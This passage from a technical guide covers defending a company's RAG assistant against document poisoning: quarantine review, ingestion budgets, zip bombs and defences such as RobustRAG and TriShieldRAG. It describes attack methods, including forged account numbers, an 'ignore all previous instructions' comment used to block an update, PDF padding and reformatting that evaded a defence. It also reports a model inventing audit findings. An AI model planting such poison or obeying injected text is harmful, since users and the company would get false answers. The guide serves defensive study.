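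If the nine poisoned documents in quarantine were as fluent as Qian's, reviewers who worked this way would stop about one of them. But the participants judged only how the passages read and did not check the facts. A reviewer who phones the supplier to check a new account number should do far better, but the call takes longer, so the same staff will review fewer documents.

The nearest evidence on workload comes from software registries, which are only an analogy. PyPI receives 700 to 800 new projects a day (PyPI, 2026). According to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, one full-time employee and a few volunteers handled over 2,000 malware reports in 2025, closing about two-thirds in under four hours and 92% in under a day. That is about six reports a day, so a small team can work quickly when it only has to review what has already been flagged.

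In the first months of its quarantine, PyPI (2024) held about 140 projects and released only one. The company should not expect a scanner to be nearly as accurate, because PyPI's administrators quarantined projects that someone had already reported. They could also look for malicious code in the package, whereas a reviewer cannot tell from the text of a forged guide that the account number is wrong.

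Automatic reports can be much less accurate. In *OSV Withdraws 157 Malware Reports After Automated False Positives*, Gooding describes how a public database listed legitimate packages as malware, including the popular web framework FastAPI. Other security tools had already imported the reports, so the errors could interrupt software builds.

#### Using a language model as the reviewer

A language model could read all 209 held documents, but it may invent problems. Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026), in *When Auditors Fabricate*, planted three errors in each of a set of academic papers and asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find them. The model found 21 of 36 errors in the smaller tests. In the largest, it found only 4 of 144 and reported errors that appeared in none of the papers, such as a "telepathic squirrel", with page numbers.

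The paper attributes the collapse to batch size, but this is doubtful. The model had found 15 of 21 errors in a batch of seven papers, and the largest test used batches of only eight. The model also had to fetch every paper from a web address, and Parekh and colleagues acknowledge that it may have failed to do so without reporting it. They tested one model, with one scored run per set-up, so the error rates may not apply to current models.

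Their remedies are easy enough to use anyway. The job can paste the document's text into the prompt, require an exact quotation for every problem the model reports, and discard any finding whose quotation does not appear in the text. This removes invented findings but does not recover missed ones. In the smaller tests, the model found 9 of 12 absurd insertions but only 6 of 12 reversed claims, which are closer to what an attacker would plant.

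### Documents that nobody reviews

If the job quarantines 209 documents a night and the reviewers check 60, the backlog grows by 149 each night. After a month it contains about 4,500 documents, and a new arrival waits about 75 nights if the reviewers take them in order.

Admitting documents automatically after, say, seven days would clear the backlog, but an attacker would only have to wait. A malicious item can reach many users while it is available. In 2026, attackers published malicious versions of litellm, a Python package, on PyPI, and users downloaded them more than 119,000 times during the attack. PyPI received 13 reports from concerned users in that time.

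Rejecting documents automatically keeps poison out but can leave errors in the corpus. Suppose a company corrects a pressure limit from 800 to 80 psi and the scanner flags the new manual. The assistant continues to give the old limit while the correction is in quarantine. If the quarantine expires before reviewers reach the correction, the system rejects it and the old manual stays live, possibly without anyone noticing.

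A sensible default is to reject unreviewed documents after a fixed period, but to alert the employee responsible for the subject well before then. A document that replaces a safety limit should go through the short run for urgent corrections instead of waiting in the queue. Any alert to the sender should leave out the score, because an attacker could use it to improve the next version.

### When to stop the whole job

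At a false positive rate of 0.25%, the nightly job holds about 50 harmless documents, but the number will vary more than chance would suggest because similar documents often arrive together. If the count has ranged from 35 to 90 over the past few months, a threshold that stops the job at 200 should rarely be triggered by accident.

This threshold does little against a careful attacker, since ten poisoned documents make up only 0.05% of the batch. It is more useful for catching mass uploads and software faults, such as a scanner update that flags every document containing a table. The company should also set a lower limit that stops the job on any night when it holds no documents, because a scanner that fails and scores every document 0 would let all the poisoned ones through.

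Thresholds for individual sources are more sensitive. If the scanner flags four of a supplier's six documents, that is two-thirds of the supplier's documents but only 0.02% of the batch. The job can hold everything from that supplier and promote the rest. A source threshold also needs a minimum count, because a single false alarm would put a source that sends one document at 100%. Microsoft Entra, which copies user accounts between systems, generally applies its error-count thresholds only after 5,000 failures. It then quarantines a job if more than 40% of operations or more than 40,000 have failed. For a supplier's documents, the minimum might be three.

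AWS's *Connect a data source* describes an optional deletion threshold in Amazon Bedrock, a commercial service for building RAG systems. If a job would delete more than a set share of the indexed documents (15% by default), it skips all its deletions. This stops a faulty connection from emptying the corpus, but doesn't stop poisoned documents from being added. It can also keep a bad document searchable. If the company deletes a forged guide at its source on the same night as many other documents, the guide stays in the index until someone notices.

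### Flooding the quarantine

Suppose an attacker puts 2,000 pages of obvious injections on a website that the job crawls. The scanner catches them all, but reviewers who check 60 a night need more than a month to clear them. The attacker may hope the reviewers start approving documents without reading them, or may want to delay a genuine update. With a job threshold of 200, the pages also stop the whole job every night until someone blocks the site.

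Separate review queues for different sources limit the damage. The company could reserve 45 of the 60 nightly reviews for suppliers and staff, leave 15 for public web pages, and reject any public pages that don't fit in their queue. It would lose little, because most of these pages are easy to replace. Setting thresholds for individual sources lets the rest of the batch go through.

Reviewers can also save time by handling similar documents from one source as a group. PyPI's *Inbound Malware Volume Report* (2023) notes that even repeated reports about the same package take time. A reviewer can safely reject a group after reading a few examples, but should not admit a group that way, because an attacker could hide one forged page among 50 harmless ones.

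An attacker with many accounts can get around limits set for each source. One spam campaign on PyPI created more than 250 accounts and 1,500 projects. PyPI responded by refusing inbox.ru email addresses, which also shut out any legitimate new users who had one.

Blocking one particular update takes much less effort. An employee who prefers the old travel policy could add the comment "ignore all previous instructions" to the new policy's wiki page. The scanner flags the page, the job holds it, and the assistant keeps using the old policy. The job can reduce this risk by falling back on the newest revision that passes the scan, which in this case contains the new policy without the comment. It should also record who made the flagged edit.

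### A harmless change to 6,000 pages

A company that changes its name might update 6,000 wiki pages in one night and add the footer "Disregard earlier versions of this page" to each. A pattern rule could flag all of them, 30% of the batch. The job rightly stops, because the number of held pages alone isn't enough to tell whether the change is genuine.

Systems that synchronise user accounts face the same difficulty. By default, Microsoft Entra Connect blocks any run with more than 500 deletions, and Microsoft lists renaming a department's folder of accounts among the ordinary causes. A related Entra service quarantines a job that exceeds its limit and lets an administrator allow or reject the deletions. It counts each run separately, so someone who spreads the deletions over several runs can stay below the limit.

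For the wiki, an administrator should approve the exact change rather than all 6,000 pages. The job can remove the approved footer and the new company name from a copy of each page, then compare the remaining text with the previous version. If 5,997 pages are otherwise unchanged, the job can admit them and send the other three through the usual scan and thresholds, because an attacker could hide a new account number among thousands of page changes made the same night.

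## Limits on what one ingestion job may add and consume

A budget on an ingestion job applies even when every document looks harmless. If a website adds 3,000 pages about pumps in one night and the scanner finds nothing suspicious in them, no quarantine threshold will stop them, because those thresholds respond only to high scores and failures.

An admission budget limits how much one source or job may add to or change in the corpus. A resource budget limits the bytes, pages, memory, time or money that one file or job may use. The 3,000 web pages might use few resources to process but exceed an admission budget of 200 new pages per website. A PDF of 50,000 pages adds only one document, but processing it could take all night.

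### How a small file becomes an expensive one

A decompression bomb is a small compressed file that expands into a huge one. DEFLATE, the usual compression method in ZIP files, can shrink data by a factor of at most 1,032. Older bombs get past this limit by putting ZIP files inside ZIP files. The best known, 42.zip, is 42 kilobytes and expands to 4.5 petabytes if a program unpacks all six layers, but to only 0.6 megabytes if it unpacks just the first.

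Fifield's *A better zip bomb* achieves a similar effect with a single layer of compression. A ZIP file ends with a directory that lists where each file inside it starts. Fifield makes 250 directory entries share one 21-kilobyte block of compressed data, which expands to about 21.8 megabytes. The program that opens the archive unpacks the block once for each entry, so a 42-kilobyte archive produces 5.5 gigabytes. A 10-megabyte version produces 281 terabytes.

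A limit on nesting stops 42.zip but not Fifield's bomb, which has no nested archives. A limit on the size of each unpacked file would probably not stop it either, because a 21.8-megabyte file is not unusually large. The job also has to limit the total unpacked size, and count the bytes as it unpacks them instead of relying on the sizes declared in the archive.

DevExpress, which sells software components, documents default limits for its ZIP library: 32,768 entries, 2 gigabytes per entry, 4 gigabytes in total and a compression ratio of 100. Fifield's small bomb exceeds the limits on total size and compression ratio. A 40-megabyte archive that expands 90-fold into two equal files stays within all four limits but fills 3.6 gigabytes of disk. An ingestion job that expects invoices and manuals can set much lower limits.

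Office files need the same checks because they are ZIP archives. Apache POI, a Java library that reads them, stops if any part expands to more than 100 times its compressed size, according to Adobe's *Package org.apache.poi.openxml4j.util*. Apache Tika's *Class SecureContentHandler* describes limits on the ratio of characters extracted to bytes read, and on how deeply archives and XML elements can be nested. The ratio limit applies only after the output reaches a minimum size, so a tiny file with a high ratio does not trigger it.

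Other files take a lot of resources to process even though they aren't unusually compressed. A PDF can reuse the same drawing commands on thousands of pages, so a file of a few megabytes may take days to render. A page can also contain a million words of hidden text, which the company pays to scan and embed. Rendering time and the amount of extracted text therefore need separate limits.

| File | What it uses up | Limit |
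|---|---|---|
| Archive with overlapping entries | Disk and memory | Total unpacked bytes |
| Archives inside archives | Disk and time | Nesting depth and total unpacked bytes |
| PDF with 50,000 pages | Rendering and OCR time | Pages per file |
| One page with a million words | Paid scanning and embedding | Extracted characters per file |
| File that sends the parser into a loop | Processor time | Seconds per file |

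*LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, an entry in OWASP's list of security risks in language-model applications, uses "denial of wallet" for attacks that run up the bill for a pay-per-use service. Its advice includes size limits, quotas for each user, timeouts and limits on queued work. The entry is about people who send too many requests to a model, but an ingestion job makes many of the same paid calls, and an attacker can trigger them just by supplying documents.

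### A budget for the nightly job

Suppose the company's 20,000 documents have five pages each, with 500 tokens per page. The scanner sends a tenth of the pages for rendering and OCR, and the job runs 1,400 probe queries at the end. The rates in this table are illustrative, not any provider's prices.

| Step | Amount | Assumed rate | Processing time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extract text | 100,000 pages | 0.1 seconds per page | 10,000 seconds | – |
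| Render pages and run OCR | 10,000 pages | 2 seconds and €0.001 per page | 20,000 seconds | €10 |
| Scan with a language model | 50 million tokens | 0.1 seconds per page, €0.50 per million tokens | 10,000 seconds | €25 |
| Embed | 50 million tokens | 0.02 seconds per page, €0.10 per million tokens | 2,000 seconds | €5 |
| Run probe queries | 1,400 queries | 5 seconds and €0.005 per query | 7,000 seconds | €7 |
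| Total | | | 49,000 seconds | €47 |

Four machines running in parallel would finish in about 3 hours 24 minutes. If the job has to finish within six hours, they can provide 86,400 seconds of processing time. The company might therefore limit the job to 86,400 seconds, €90 and 180,000 pages, which leaves room for a busier night than usual.

If an attacker submits the 50,000-page PDF and every page needs OCR, processing it at 2.22 seconds per page would take 111,000 seconds. That exceeds the whole job's budget and adds €65 to the bill. A limit of 500 pages per file would cap this at 1,110 seconds and €0.65.

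The attacker could split the PDF into 100 files of 500 pages, so the company also needs a limit for each source, such as 2,000 pages a night. An attacker with many websites could get around that limit too. If all public websites share a limit of 15,000 pages, they can add at most 33,300 seconds and about €20, and the job still finishes on time.

These limits will sometimes stop a harmless file, such as a 1,200-page parts catalogue, and someone can then approve a higher limit for that file. CoreMedia's *Search Manual*, for a content-management product that uses Tika, notes that the check for decompression bombs can raise false alarms and explains how to relax it or turn it off. Raising the limit for one approved file is safer, because turning off the check also removes the job's protection from every other file.

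### When the job reaches a limit

If a file exceeds a limit, the job should stop the process handling it, discard any partial output, record which limit it hit and move on. In CoreMedia's product, Tika extracts no text from a suspected bomb and logs a warning. That keeps the file's text out of the index, but someone has to read the log, or a genuine manual that was wrongly flagged could be missing for months. The job should also count failed attempts. Otherwise it may restart after every crash and pay to process the same batch again.

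If a document exceeds the 500-page limit, it is safer to hold the whole file until someone splits it or raises the limit than to index only the first 500 pages, because a warning on page 501 may change the meaning of an instruction on page 20.

When the whole job runs short of time or money, skipping the remaining checks and indexing the documents anyway is dangerous. Suppose the language-model scan stops after €25 of calls but the embedding step continues. An attacker can submit long, harmless manuals to use up the €25, then add a short document with a planted instruction that nothing scans. The log might still show the job as successful. Gemini's web chat had a similar weakness, since padding a PDF with harmless pages was enough to get past its defence.

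OWASP recommends that an overloaded system keep working in part instead of failing completely. An ingestion job should do this by admitting fewer documents while still running every check on each one. It can stop accepting documents, run the probe queries on those that have passed, promote them and leave the others for the next night. It has to reserve the 7,000 seconds and €7 for the probe queries from the start so that it can still test the staging index.

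Documents left over from the previous night should not always go to the back of the queue, because an attacker who submits a large batch every night could then delay them indefinitely. Separate limits for each source prevent this. Urgent safety corrections can use the short run.

### What admission budgets count

The company needs at least three admission budgets.

- **New documents.** The pump supplier usually sends about six documents a night, so the company might hold everything after the twentieth.
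- **Edits to existing documents.** One employee account might be allowed to change or delete 30 wiki pages a night. These need their own limit because an edited page keeps its place on the allow-list and its trust value, and an edit can remove a correct answer as well as add a false one.
- **Chunks from one source near one topic.** The supplier might have at most two chunks that compete to answer questions about its bank account.

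The first two limits can apply to each night separately, but the third has to cover everything already in the corpus. Otherwise, a vendor could add one flattering page a night and fill the top five results by the end of the week.

A check that compares a source's chunks with one another and holds any group with very similar embeddings can miss chunks near the same topic. Five chunks can each have a similarity of 0.82 to the buyer's question, enough to outrank every genuine chunk, but a similarity of only about 0.67 to one another, because each embedding can differ from the question's in a different direction. A limit on groups with similarities above 0.8 would miss them.

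It is better to limit how many of the top results for each question come from one source. The ingestion job can check this by running its probe queries and the questions it writes from the new documents. For questions that nobody anticipated, the retriever can apply the limit itself by taking only the best one or two chunks from each source. This requires the ingestion job to attach a reliable source label to every chunk.

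### Does a cap limit influence?

A cap of 20 new documents per source seems to offer strong protection. Twenty documents are only 0.002% of a corpus of a million, which suggests that one source can hardly influence the answers.

Even 20 malicious documents can affect an answer, because they compete only with the few chunks closest to the question. Any cap above zero still allows a single-document attack such as CorruptRAG. An edit cap has the same weakness, because an employee allowed 30 edits needs only one to change a digit on the payments page.

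Caps also fail if an attacker controls many sources. With a limit of one document per account, an attacker with five accounts can fill the top five results. The company should apply each limit to all the sources one party controls, as far as it can tell, and make anonymous sources share a single limit.

A cap on documents may not limit the number of chunks. A 40-page guide with two chunks per page produces 80 chunks, and if an attacker repeats the forged account number in every section, that one document might fill all of the top five retrieved chunks.

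If the retriever takes at most c chunks from each source, and an attacker controls at most s sources, at most c × s of the retrieved passages come from the attacker. This bound doesn't limit how much harm those passages do. It is useful when the system can still answer correctly with that many bad passages.

### RobustRAG

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustRAG, a system designed to tolerate a limited number of bad passages. The model answers the question from each passage separately, or from small groups of passages, and the system then combines the answers. A planted passage can therefore affect only the answer from its own group.

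The guarantee is easiest to see with a vote. Suppose the retriever returns five genuine passages about the supplier's account:

| Rank | Answer from this passage alone |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40718823 |
| 2 | 40718823 |
| 3 | An account that has since closed |
| 4 | 40718823 |
| 5 | 40718823 |

An attacker who gets one passage into the top five displaces the fifth genuine passage. Of the four that remain, three support the right account and one supports the closed account. The attacker does best by adding a second passage for the closed account, but the right account still wins by three votes to two.

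Two planted passages displace the fourth and fifth genuine ones, leaving three that support the correct answer two to one. If both planted passages support the closed account, the wrong answer wins three to two.

In general, let b be the number of bad passages. The answer is safe, whatever the bad passages contain, if

votes for the leading answer − votes for the runner-up > b

where only the genuine passages that remain in the top-k count. The attacker may know the defence, the model and the question, because none of these gives a planted passage more than one vote.

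#### Answers in free text

Votes work for multiple-choice questions, but a model may word the same free-text answer in several ways. One version of RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. It discards the rare keywords and asks the model to answer from the rest, without the passages. Another version adds up the probabilities that the model assigns to the next word when it reads each passage separately.

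With the settings Xiang and colleagues used for short answers, a keyword has to appear in 20% of the answers or in three answers, whichever is fewer. If ten passages give an answer, the forged account number has to appear in two of those answers, so a single planted passage isn't enough. If only five passages give an answer, one planted passage is enough, and the model would see both the real and the forged number. A higher threshold would prevent this but would also discard correct details that only one passage contains.

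#### What the guarantee costs

Xiang and colleagues measured the share of questions guaranteed a correct answer when one of ten passages is bad. The table gives their results for Llama-2-7B. The ranges cover the different ways of combining answers.

| Task | Ordinary RAG, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice news questions | 79% | 78% | 69% |
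| Short answers about the news | 61% | 61–64% | 31–34% |
| Natural Questions | 57% | 53–56% | 31–36% |
| Biographies (score out of 100) | 72 | 62–71 | 39–46 |

RobustRAG lowered accuracy only slightly on short answers, but it lowered scores on biographies by up to ten points. The largest drop on short answers was seven points, with Mistral-7B. That drop disappeared when the model read the passages in groups of three, but the guarantee then covered fewer questions. RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG. The tests used only 100 questions per task, and 50 biographies, so differences of a few points mean little.

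The guaranteed figures assume the worst possible passage. Against two actual attacks, each using one bad passage, the attacker's answer appeared for at most 15% of questions, compared with up to 97% for ordinary RAG on short answers. When five of ten passages were bad, the guarantee covered no questions.

Calculating the guarantee requires the right answer and a set of passages known to be genuine. The company could calculate it for its probe queries on a reviewed corpus, but not for a buyer's live question. RobustRAG also struggles with questions that need facts from several passages.

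### Which cap makes the assumption true?

RobustRAG's guarantee depends on a limit, b, on the number of bad passages in the results for each question. A cap on chunks per source in the top-k provides this limit. If the retriever takes one chunk from each source and the attacker controls one source, b is 1. With two chunks per source and two hostile sources, b is 4. A cap on new documents per night or on an attacker's share of the whole corpus does not provide such a limit.

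Public websites need a shared cap because anyone can register more of them. If they can supply only one passage in total, b stays at 1 even when the attacker owns 50 sites.

The cap also removes genuine votes. Suppose the account number appears in the supplier's guide, finance's payment records and the signed contract. If the company treats these as three sources with one chunk each, the right number gets three votes, and one planted passage cannot change the result. If an attacker takes over the supplier's mailbox and replaces the guide, the right number still wins two to one. But if all the genuine copies come from the supplier, the cap leaves only one of them. A single planted web page can then force a tie, and counting votes cannot show which number is right. For a fact with only one source, the company still has to confirm changes by phone.

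The guarantee in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* is much weaker. It assumes that the model answers correctly whenever more than half of the retrieved texts are harmless, which the single-document attacks contradict. It also uses the poisoned share of the whole corpus as the chance that a retrieved text is poisoned, although attackers write their texts to be retrieved. Even if both assumptions held, the formula would be of little use. If x is the poisoned share that survives the RAGuard filters, the paper's lower limit on accuracy is:

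1 − exp(−k × x × (½ − x)² / 3)

With five passages, this never exceeds about 3%, and it falls to zero when no poison is left.

### Other defences at question time

RobustRAG needs several passages that can each answer the question, but Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025) argue in *RAGPart & RAGMask* that real systems often lack them. Their two defences try to stop poisoned documents from being retrieved. RAGPart splits each document into fragments, embeds them separately and averages different combinations of the embeddings, which dilutes the effect of any fragment that an attacker has tuned to the question. RAGMask hides a few words of a retrieved document at a time and deletes those whose removal sharply lowers the document's similarity to the question.

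Both defences reduced the retrieval of poisoned documents in tests with four kinds of attack and four retrievers. The attacks added text to documents unrelated to the question to make them rank highly, and the tests did not measure whether a model gave a wrong answer. Pathmanathan and colleagues acknowledge that neither defence can stop a false document that is relevant to the question, such as one that names Berlin as the capital of France. The forged invoicing guide is one such document. RAGPart would also use more of the ingestion budget, because with five fragments combined three at a time, the company would store ten embeddings for each document instead of one.

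*GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) looks for groups of poisoned passages instead. It retrieves ten passages, removes near-duplicates, groups the rest by the similarity of their embeddings and deletes the most suspicious group of three or more. It treats a group as more suspicious if it is large, tight and closely matches the question. With five poisoned passages per question, the attack success rate, averaged across six models, ranged from 0.8% to 16.2% depending on the attack and the question set.

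Jiao and colleagues also tested RobustRAG on the same ten passages. The ranges cover the three question sets.

| Model | Poisoned passages | No defence | RobustRAG | GuardRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3 | 22–32% | 24–30% | 0–12% |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 23–40% | 30–37% | 0–8% |
| Llama-2-13B | 3 | 68–74% | 20–33% | 3–12% |
| Llama-2-13B | 5 | 77–87% | 62–76% | 2–8% |

RobustRAG helped Llama considerably with three poisoned passages but much less with five, which was half of the passages. It made little difference to GPT-4o in either case.

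An attacker who knows how GuardRAG works can spread out the poisoned passages so they don't form a tight group. This raised the attack success rate to 23%, still well below the 77% without a defence. Genuine passages that agree with one another can also look like a planted group. When Jiao and colleagues added paraphrases of correct passages to a clean corpus, accuracy fell from 90% to 72%.

GuardRAG never deletes a group of fewer than three passages, so it doesn't protect against one or two planted passages. If the company caps each source at two chunks, a single hostile source can't reach that minimum, and GuardRAG adds protection only when an attacker uses several sources to get around the cap.

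## How poisoning tests are run and read

A poisoning test estimates how much poison a company's source checks, scans, thresholds and budgets would stop. The company plants poisoned documents in a copy of the corpus, asks the questions those documents target, and counts how often the system gives the attacker's answer. It also asks the same questions without the planted documents, because the system may answer some of them wrong anyway.

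### Five measures

Suppose the company writes 200 forged documents, each aimed at a different question, and runs them through a copy of the nightly job with 20,000 harmless documents. The checks hold 150 of the forgeries, so 50 enter the test index. The retriever returns 40 of them for their target questions, and the model gives the false answer to 24 of those questions.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
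|---|---|---|
| Share of poison stopped at ingestion | 150 of 200 planted documents | 75% |
| Share of poison retrieved | 40 of 200 planted documents | 20% |
| Attack success rate (ASR) | 24 of 200 target questions | 12% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | 50 of 20,000 harmless documents held | 0.25% |
| Accuracy on clean questions | 460 of 500 ordinary questions answered correctly | 92% |

The ASR of 12% depends heavily on the checks at ingestion. Of the 50 forgeries that got past them, 24 (48%) worked. The ASR could therefore rise to nearly half if an attacker finds a way past the scanner, so the company should record both figures. It should also measure accuracy on clean questions with the checks off, since the checks may have held documents that some answers need.

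Many papers report retrieval as an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the top-k that is poisoned) with recall (the share of the planted texts that reach the top-k):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is a poor way to compare attacks that use different numbers of documents. If an attacker plants one document and it reaches the top five, recall is 1 but precision is only 0.2, so F1 is 0.33. If an attacker plants five and they all reach the top five, F1 is 1.

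A defence can do very well on one measure and very badly on another. In their 2025 benchmark, Zhang and colleagues ran two filters on passages retrieved from a mixture of harmless texts and poisoned texts from Zou and colleagues.

| Measure | Perplexity filter | TrustRAG's filter |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned texts caught | 4% | 97% |
| Harmless texts wrongly flagged | 0% | 94% |
| All texts classified correctly | 52% | 49% |

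The perplexity filter kept almost all of the texts, while TrustRAG removed almost all of them. The last row doesn't show this difference because about half of the texts were poisoned, so a filter that treats every text the same way is right about half the time.

A low ASR can mislead in the same way, since a system that refuses every question never gives a false answer. On a version of the SQuAD question set with many extra correct texts, Zou and colleagues' attack succeeded on 4% of questions without a defence and 6% with TrustRAG. TrustRAG also cut the share of correct answers from 89% to 53%.

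### Thirteen attacks and seven defences

The benchmark covers 13 attacks. Seven try to make the system give a false answer, three try to make it refuse a chosen question, and three try to make it refuse any question that contains a trigger. Zhang and colleagues tested the attacks on five public question sets, with 100 target questions for each kind of attack. GPT-4o-mini answered from five passages, and a model also judged the answers. They left out every question to which the system already gave the attacker's answer, so any success came from the attack.

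On Natural Questions, Zou and colleagues' attack succeeded on 62% of questions when the attacker did not know the retriever. Filters based on perplexity and embedding length left the success rate at 60% to 61%. TrustRAG lowered it to 5%, with 68% of answers correct, compared with 82% for the undefended system before the attack. RobustRAG held the success rates of the seven false-answer attacks to between 23% and 31%, but a planted instruction to refuse still worked on 53% of questions.

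#### Adding correct documents

Zhang and colleagues also made two expanded versions of each question set, using GPT-4o-mini to write either 5 or 30 extra texts that supported the correct answer to each target question. The table gives the ASR on Natural Questions.

| Attack | Original corpus | 5 correct texts added per question | 30 added per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, retriever unknown | 62% | 11% | 3% |
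| CorruptRAG, simpler variant | 89% | 14% | 0% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten variant | 88% | 50% | 20% |
| Planted instruction to refuse | 85% | 3% | 2% |

The smaller expansion added only 500 texts to a corpus of 2.7 million, an increase of less than 0.02%. It had a far larger effect than Qian got by making a corpus 210 times as large, because every added text was about a target question. In the original corpus, most questions had only one correct text in the top five.

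These figures are close to a best case. The researchers knew which questions the attacker had chosen, and they put the exact question at the start of each added text to help it rank highly. A company can do something similar for the few questions where a wrong answer would be expensive, but not for every question staff might ask. For instance, its finance department could publish several pages that each confirm how to pay suppliers.

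The added texts also account for part of TrustRAG's 94% false positive rate. They were all about the same question and began with the same words, so they formed the sort of cluster that TrustRAG deletes. When the top five texts came from the original corpus and contained no poison, TrustRAG flagged 26% of harmless texts, close to the 24% that Kumar and Sahaym measured.

#### Settings that change the result

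Zou and colleagues reported an attack success rate (ASR) of 97% for the attack that reached 62% in this benchmark. One cause of the gap was the model that wrote the poisoned texts. The ASR was 62% with GPT-4o-mini as the writer and 84% with GPT-4.1, although the same model answered the questions and the retriever found the texts about equally often. Zhang and colleagues put the cost of running the attack on one question set at about $10 with GPT-4o-mini and $96 with GPT-4.1. An operator who tests with the cheaper writer will get a lower ASR, which makes the system look safer.

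The similarity formula mattered even more. Phantom, a trigger-based attack, never succeeded when the retriever ranked texts by cosine similarity, but it succeeded on 97% of Natural Questions when the retriever used the dot product, which also favors embeddings with larger magnitudes. A company that saw no successful attacks under cosine similarity and later switched to the dot product to speed up its searches would have no evidence that it was still safe.

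### Long documents, reworded questions and rival attackers

Most published tests plant short passages and then ask each question in exactly the words the attacker expected. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Confundo* that ordinary processing weakens the attacks used in such tests, for instance when a chunk boundary splits the poisoned passage. They also found that slightly rewording the question could halve an attack's effectiveness.

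Suppose a 40-word poisoned passage sits at a random place in a long manual that is split into 200-word chunks. A chunk boundary cuts through the passage about 20% of the time. Overlapping consecutive chunks by 40 words, which is meant to keep genuine sentences intact, also guarantees that at least one chunk contains the whole passage. Even when the passage is intact, its chunk contains 160 other words, which probably make the chunk's embedding less similar to the question than the passage's own embedding would be.

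A low ASR from running an old attack through the company's pipeline doesn't show that the pipeline is safe, because an attacker can prepare for chunking and rewording. Hu and colleagues trained a small language model to write such poison, rewarding text that ranked highly in several retrievers, misled a stand-in model, survived rewording and processing, and had low perplexity. The attacker doesn't need to query the target system. In realistic conditions, the trained model's poison was up to 1.68 times as effective as earlier attacks at producing false answers, and up to 6 times as effective at biasing opinions.

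Tests also usually have only one attacker. If three vendors each want the assistant to recommend their own pump, their documents compete for the same five places. In *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested seven attacks under this kind of competition. In each round, two to seven attackers promoted different wrong answers to the same question. The researchers rotated the answers among the attackers so that none benefited from having the most believable one.

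| Attack | ASR alone | ASR against rivals |
|---|---|---|
| GASLITE | 87% | 58% |
| Zou and colleagues, retriever known | 84% | 12% |
| Zou and colleagues, retriever unknown | 74% | 8% |
| AdvDecoding | 49% | 11% |

AdvDecoding did much worse than the 74% attack when each had the corpus to itself, but slightly better when they had rivals. To rank the attacks, Chen and colleagues gave each one a strength θ, using a model that statisticians also apply to sports results:

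chance that A beats B = e^θA / (e^θA + e^θB)

GASLITE's strength was 1.69 and that of Zou and colleagues' stronger version was 0.11, so GASLITE should win about 83% of contests between them.

Competition among attackers doesn't necessarily help the user. If four vendors each get the assistant to give their planted answer a fifth of the time, each has an attack success rate (ASR) of 20%, but the assistant is wrong 80% of the time. For questions that attract rivals, such as which pump to buy, the company should count all wrong answers. A question about the supplier's account number is less likely to attract several attackers at once, so a single attacker's ASR is more relevant.

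### TriShieldRAG

Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TriShieldRAG*, built a defence with three layers, tested it against a published attack, and then changed the attack to get past it. The defence works as follows:

1. The Ingest Guard scores each new document and blocks it if the score is 0.5 or more.
2. The Retrieval Scorer gives each retrieved document a trust value and drops those below 0.35.
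3. Three language models from different companies answer the question, and the system accepts an answer that at least two of them give. If they disagree, it discards the least trusted third of the documents, retrieves again and takes a second vote.

The Ingest Guard calculates a repetition score p, a pattern score a and an outlier score o, and combines them:

score = max(p, a, 0.7 × o + 0.3 × max(p, a))

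The pattern score p rises by 0.5 if the document contains a target question word for word, by 0.3 if it contains a stock phrase such as "verified records", and by 0.4 if it is short and includes a brief question. The outlier score o measures how far a document's embedding lies from the centre of the corpus, but the released software never calculates that centre, so o was always 0. In practice, the overall score was the larger of p and a.

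#### The original attack

The test used the full Natural Questions corpus of 2.7 million passages and 100 target questions, with the five poisoned texts that Zou and colleagues had released for each question. TriShieldRAG cut the attack success rate from 79% to 1%.

All 500 poisoned texts scored exactly 0.5, and the whole score came from the copied question. If the rule had been "more than 0.5" instead of "0.5 or more", the Ingest Guard would have admitted them all. With the rule as set, it blocked the poison for 99 of the 100 questions. The result is therefore very little evidence about the other two layers, which had almost no poison left to catch.

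The rule fired on every text, so the guard's list of questions to look for must have included all the attacker's targets, an advantage that a real guard would lack.

#### A change of formatting

For the adaptive test, Mohanty and colleagues removed the copied question and gave each document an ordinary title taken from its own text. They left the false passages unchanged and did not use the retriever. The pattern score fell to 0, and the combined scores were between 0.10 and 0.31. All 500 documents passed the Ingest Guard, as did all 500 from each of two other corpora, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO.

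| Question set | Attack | ASR, no defence | ASR, TriShieldRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Original | 79% | 1% |
| Natural Questions | Reformatted | 56% | 62% |
| HotpotQA | Original | 89% | 10% |
| HotpotQA | Reformatted | 86% | 85% |

On Natural Questions, leaving the question out of the poisoned texts lowered the attack's success against the undefended system from 79% to 56%, because such texts are either less likely to be retrieved or less likely to mislead the model. Mohanty and colleagues' claim that the change has no downside for the attacker is therefore not quite true. But an attacker facing TriShieldRAG would gladly accept that loss, since the change raises success against that defense from 1% to 62%.

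They also conclude that the defence did harm on Natural Questions, which is less certain. The results varied little between repeated runs, but every run used the same 100 questions, so the runs show only how much the models' answers vary by chance. A different 100 questions could easily have moved either figure by several points, and on HotpotQA the difference ran the other way. It is safer to conclude that the defence gave no measurable protection on either set.

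#### Why the other layers didn't help

The Retrieval Scorer calculates trust as

trust = 0.45 × provenance + 0.35 × consistency + 0.20 × relevance

where consistency is the share of a document's words that also occur in the other retrieved documents. The idea is that a false document will stand out from several true ones. But a language model writes all the poisoned texts for a question to support the same false claim, so they tend to use the same words. Suppose the top five contains two forgeries of 50 words that have 40 words in common, and three genuine passages that each share 28 of their 50 words with the others. The forgeries then have a consistency of 0.8 and the genuine passages only 0.56, although the genuine passages are in the majority.

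Mohanty and colleagues expected poisoned text to overtake genuine text once it made up half of the retrieved documents. They then varied the poisoned share to measure the point at which this happened.

| Corpus | Poisoned share at which the consistency check inverts |
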